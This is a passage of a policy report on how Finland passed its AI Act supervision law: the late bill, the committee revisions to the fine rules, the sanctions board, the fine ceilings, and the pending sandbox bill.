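Parliament's Transport and Communications Committee commented on the spending framework in May 2026, in *Valiokunnan lausunto LiVL 12/2026 vp*. The committee wanted Traficom to prioritise the tasks most critical to society and was particularly concerned about funding for cybersecurity. It did not mention AI supervision, which may therefore have to compete for funds with work the committee considers more urgent.

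A shortage of AI specialists at Traficom would also affect the other seven authorities. The Government expected them to need fewer specialists of their own because they could turn to Traficom for help. If Traficom cannot hire enough, the others will have to pay for more of their own or supervise AI systems without the expertise they need.

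## How did the bill pass, why was it late, and what did Parliament change?

Parliament passed the bill on 12 December 2025, more than four months after the EU deadline, mainly because the Government did not submit it until May. Parliament left the division of supervision almost unchanged but rewrote the rules on fines after the Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against Finland's constitution, found them too unclear. It also gave every decision on fines to a single board.

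### From draft to law

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment split the legislation into two bills. In slides from September 2025, the ministry's specialist Laitinen (2025) described the first as covering authorities and penalties and the second as mainly covering the regulatory sandbox. The first bill became the Supervision Act and four shorter laws amending the acts on market surveillance, the enforcement of fines, the Financial Supervisory Authority and the Energy Authority.

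| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ministry sends out the draft for consultation |
| 4 December 2024 | The consultation ends |
| 8 May 2025 | The Government submits the bill, HE 46/2025 |
| 14 May 2025 | Parliament holds the referral debate and sends the bill to committees |
| May–November 2025 | Three committees give their opinions (LiVL 8/2025, SiVL 7/2025, PeVL 33/2025) to the Commerce Committee |
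| 28 November 2025 | The Commerce Committee's report, TaVM 18/2025, reaches the plenary |
| 2 December 2025 | First reading: Parliament settles the content of the laws |
| 10 December 2025 | Debate in the second reading |
| 12 December 2025 | Parliament passes the laws (reply EV 162/2025) |
| 22 December 2025 | The President signs the Supervision Act |
| 29 December 2025 | The Ministry of Justice publishes it |
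| 1 January 2026 | The Act takes effect |

The Government wanted the laws in force by 2 August 2025, which left Parliament less than three months, with the summer break approaching. The Commerce Committee said the bill arrived too late for Parliament's spring timetable for urgent government bills.

Once the deadline had passed, the committee preferred 1 January 2026 as the start date because related legislation was due to change that day. The bill the minister presented in May divided supervision among ten authorities. The new Finnish Supervisory Agency was about to take over the work of several older authorities, including three of these ten, so the final Act has eight. New general rules on when unpaid fines lapse also took effect in January, which let the committee drop a temporary rule on this from the bill.

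By the committee's account, the main cause of the delay was the Government's late submission of the bill. Even if the Government had submitted it earlier, the bill might have missed the deadline because the rules on fines needed so much rewriting.

### What the five-month gap meant

The AI Act's first eight bans took effect in February 2025, and Finland should have had supervisors and penalties in place for them by August 2025. But until January 2026, no Finnish authority could use the Act's powers to inspect a system, order a company to stop using it or propose a fine.

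The Act as published in Suomen säädöskokoelma does not close this gap retroactively. Under section 29, the fines for prohibited practices in section 21 do not apply to violations that took place before the Act came into force. If an employer used AI to read its staff's emotions from March to November 2025, it broke EU law, but the sanctions board cannot fine it for this. If the employer carried on into 2026, the board can fine it for the later period, and the Data Protection Ombudsman can order it to stop.

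Finland had little choice, because a fine for the earlier period would have been retroactive punishment. The gap also affected fewer companies than its length suggests, because the transparency obligations and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The Ombudsman could still use data protection law against many of the prohibited practices, since they usually involve personal data.

### Three short debates

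Parliament (Eduskunta) debated the bill in plenary three times. At the referral debate in May 2025, Minister of Economic Affairs Wille Rydman presented it as the minimum EU law required. The minutes, Eduskunta's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning som kompletterar EU:s förordning* (2025), also record his worry that the EU might regulate itself out of AI development.

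Some members feared that supervision would be too weak, and others feared that it would be too heavy. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Social Democrat who had worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, thought companies would be slow to adopt AI if the authorities could not afford to advise them. She thought this, rather than the regulation itself, would limit growth. Rydman replied that later stages might well need more money.

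Mikko Polvinen of the Finns Party warned against building a heavier supervisory system than the EU required. Anne Rintamäki, from the same party, cited a ministry study that mentioned high fines as a threat to business, but thought some deterrent was necessary. Oras Tynkkynen of the Greens spoke about the electricity use of data centres and payment for artists whose work AI companies use, neither of which the bill covered.

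Only two members spoke at the first reading in December, according to Parliament's minutes. One was Juha Hänninen of the National Coalition Party, who gave nearly the same speech in all three debates. Hänninen supported the divided model because AI has so many uses, and named the police, Customs and the Border Guard as examples of authorities responsible for their own fields. Of these, only Customs supervises AI systems under the Act. The police and the Border Guard use AI, and the Ombudsman supervises them.

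The last debate, on 10 December, was mostly about money. Hanna Holopainen of the Greens objected to giving Traficom a new task without funding while cutting its budget by about €14 million a year (Eduskunta, 2025). Holopainen proposed changing the reasoning in the Commerce Committee's report, and the Social Democrat Lauri Lyly supported it.

Parliament rejected it two days later by 113 votes to 48, with 38 members absent. The minutes of 12 December show that this vote concerned only the reasoning. Parliament passed the laws themselves without a vote, so the 48 members did not vote against AI supervision.

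No speaker in any of the debates raised the legal problems with the fines. The committees found and solved those.

### What the Constitutional Law Committee objected to

The Constitutional Law Committee said Parliament could pass the bill as an ordinary law only if it corrected the rules on fines. Otherwise, the bill would have needed the much more demanding procedure for laws that depart from the constitution. The Commerce Committee's report sets out the objections and the changes the committee made in response.

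First, the bill did not describe the offences clearly enough. It identified the prohibited practices by referring to the AI Act, so a company had to look up the EU regulation to find out what it could be fined for. The Constitutional Law Committee is slightly less strict about administrative fines than about criminal law, but it still requires exact references and some description of the punishable act in the penalty provision itself. The Commerce Committee therefore copied the bans into section 21.

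It copied seven of the eight bans that existed at the time. It left out the ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which the AI Act allows only in narrow exceptions. The reason is that only a public authority can break this ban in Finland, and the Act does not allow fines against authorities.

The bill also did not show which of the AI Act's several maximum fines applied to which offence. A new section 23 links each maximum fine to particular sections of the Finnish law.

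The Constitutional Law Committee also wanted an explicit duty to keep fines proportionate, if EU law left room for one, because the maximum fines are so high. Under section 23, the board must consider the type, seriousness and duration of the violation, the seriousness of its consequences, and the other factors in Article 99 of the AI Act.

Parliament's largest change concerned who decides on fines. The bill let each supervisory authority impose fines of up to €100,000 in its own field and left only larger ones to the sanctions board. The Constitutional Law Committee saw a risk that the authorities would treat similar cases differently. It was also uneasy that a single official might decide on a fine of nearly €100,000, and it could not always tell from the bill which authority could impose a fine.

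The Commerce Committee removed the threshold, so the board now decides on every fine. This should make fines more consistent, and it keeps the authority that investigates a company from deciding alone. But even a fine of a few thousand euros has to go through a board with members from seven authorities. The committee expected the change to help most at the start and left open whether Parliament should revise the system after seeing how it works in practice.

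### Smaller changes

The Commerce Committee also shortened the list of offences. It removed fines for breaches of accessibility rules, which other Finnish laws already enforce, and for misuse of the CE mark, which is already a crime. It removed the fine for deployers who fail to inform a person about a decision made with a high-risk system, because it was not sure the AI Act required a penalty for this and thought the duty partly overlapped with data protection law.

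The bill exempted Parliament's proceedings and its central office, but covered its other offices unless their AI systems were closely connected with parliamentary work. The Constitutional Law Committee thought it safer to exempt all the offices, and the Commerce Committee agreed. The exemption therefore extends to the National Audit Office and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. If the audit office used AI to select job applicants, no authority would supervise the system under the Finnish Act.

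### The sanctions board

The board has nine members, all of them civil servants, and each has a deputy. Traficom appoints the chair, and the Data Protection Ombudsman appoints the vice-chair. The Finnish Supervisory Agency appoints three members, probably because it took over from three of the authorities in the original bill. Tukes, Fimea, the Energy Authority and the Financial Supervisory Authority appoint one each. Members serve for three years and must know AI systems, the relevant law and supervision in their own authority's field. The chair and vice-chair also need legal expertise.

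The board can impose the fine that a supervisory authority proposes, raise or lower it, or decide against a fine. It can decide only if the chair or vice-chair, at least half of the ordinary members and, in most cases, a member appointed by the authority that made the proposal are present. It decides by majority vote, and if the vote is tied, it must choose the option more lenient to the company.

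The member from the proposing authority can explain the technical side of the case, but also votes on their own employer's proposal. The board is closer to a panel of supervisors than to a court, even though the Act requires members to be independent and impartial and the other eight can outvote the proposing authority's member.

Customs is a supervisory authority for some toys but does not appoint a board member. Read literally, the attendance rule would prevent the board from deciding on a proposal from Customs, because nobody could fill the required seat. Parliament has time to correct this, as the rules for high-risk AI in toys apply only from August 2028.

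A company can appeal a fine to an administrative court. Because at most three fines are expected a year, the board may take a long time to develop a settled practice, and one or two court rulings could influence that practice considerably.

### How large the fines can be

Section 23 adopts the AI Act's three ceilings on fines and its more lenient rule for small and medium-sized companies. The Commerce Committee extended that rule to micro-enterprises because the AI Act mentions start-ups, a term with no established definition.

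The table shows the resulting maximum for a large company with a turnover of €1 billion and a small company with €8 million.

| Violation | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €70 million | €560,000 |
| High-risk rules or transparency | €30 million | €240,000 |
| False or misleading information | €10 million | €80,000 |

Each figure is 7%, 3% or 1% of turnover, which is more than the AI Act's fixed sum for the large company and less than it for the small one.

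These are upper limits. The board can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. It cannot impose one for a minor violation, if a fine would be clearly unreasonable, or more than five years after the violation ended. It also cannot fine a company while the police, a prosecutor or a court is dealing with the same act as a suspected crime, or after a final judgment on it.

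Public bodies are exempt from fines. The exemption covers state and municipal authorities, the wellbeing services counties that run public health care, independent public institutions, the Office of the President and Finland's two national churches. A public hospital that uses a high-risk system without human oversight therefore cannot receive a fine, although a private clinic can. The supervisor can still order the hospital to correct this, and the board can fine the company that supplied the system if it has broken its own duties.

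Some duties carry no fine for anyone, including the rule on AI literacy, which already applies. Section 14 lists the violations for which a provider can be fined, but it leaves out the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a recruitment system often gives wrong results, the supervisor can order the provider to fix it, but the board cannot impose a fine for the inaccuracy alone. The board can impose one if the provider discovers that the system breaks the rules and does not correct it immediately.

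### A ban without a fine

Copying the bans into Finnish law solved the constitutional problem, but it means section 21 can become out of date. When the EU adds a ban to the AI Act, the ban applies in Finland directly, but section 21 stays the same until Parliament amends it.

This happened within a year. In May 2026 the European Parliament (2026) announced that its provisional deal with the member states included a ban on "nudifier" apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, but section 21 does not include it.

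The Ombudsman can order the provider of such an app to withdraw it and threaten a conditional fine if the provider disobeys, but cannot propose a fine for having offered the app. Traficom could propose a fine if the app's images lacked the required machine-readable marks, but that is a different violation with a lower maximum fine. The police can also investigate if using the app is a crime.

The bill's original reference to the AI Act might have covered the new ban automatically, but the Constitutional Law Committee had found that kind of reference too vague.

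### The second bill and the regulatory sandbox

The second bill could correct this, since it amends the same Act. The bill's main purpose is to set up the regulatory sandbox for developing and testing AI systems. Under the AI Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith are not fined for violations in the sandbox.

The Finnish Government's draft bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi*, would have Traficom set up and run the sandbox. Other supervisory authorities would take part in their own fields. The bill would also regulate tests in real conditions outside the sandbox and create a permit procedure for police use of remote biometric identification on recordings after an event.

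The consultation ended on 2 June 2025. Some respondents objected that Traficom could not make decisions that bind another supervisory authority, for example by admitting a medical AI system to the sandbox against Fimea's advice. The ministry's working group then discussed whether Traficom should have to follow the other authority's view. Traficom has the same difficulty in its coordinating role.

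The draft had aimed for the law to take effect in February 2026. By September 2025 the ministry (TEM in Finnish) did not plan to submit the bill until spring 2026, and it missed that date too. In May 2026 the working group was still revising the sections on the authorities' tasks and had just begun to discuss those on registration, according to the minutes of its 32nd meeting, TEM's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 32. kokous* (2026). Some sections also depended on rules that the Commission had not yet finished.

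The group discussed section 21 at that meeting and noted that the Digital Omnibus would require changes to Finnish law. The minutes do not mention the nudification ban, so it is uncertain whether the second bill will add it. The group's term ended on 30 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the Government has submitted the bill since then.

The delay matters more for fines under the nudification ban than for the sandbox. The EU has moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027, which gives Finland time to pass the law and Traficom some time to prepare. The nudification ban already applies, but section 21 does not yet cover it. If Parliament adds it later, the board will probably be unable to fine companies for what they did before the change.
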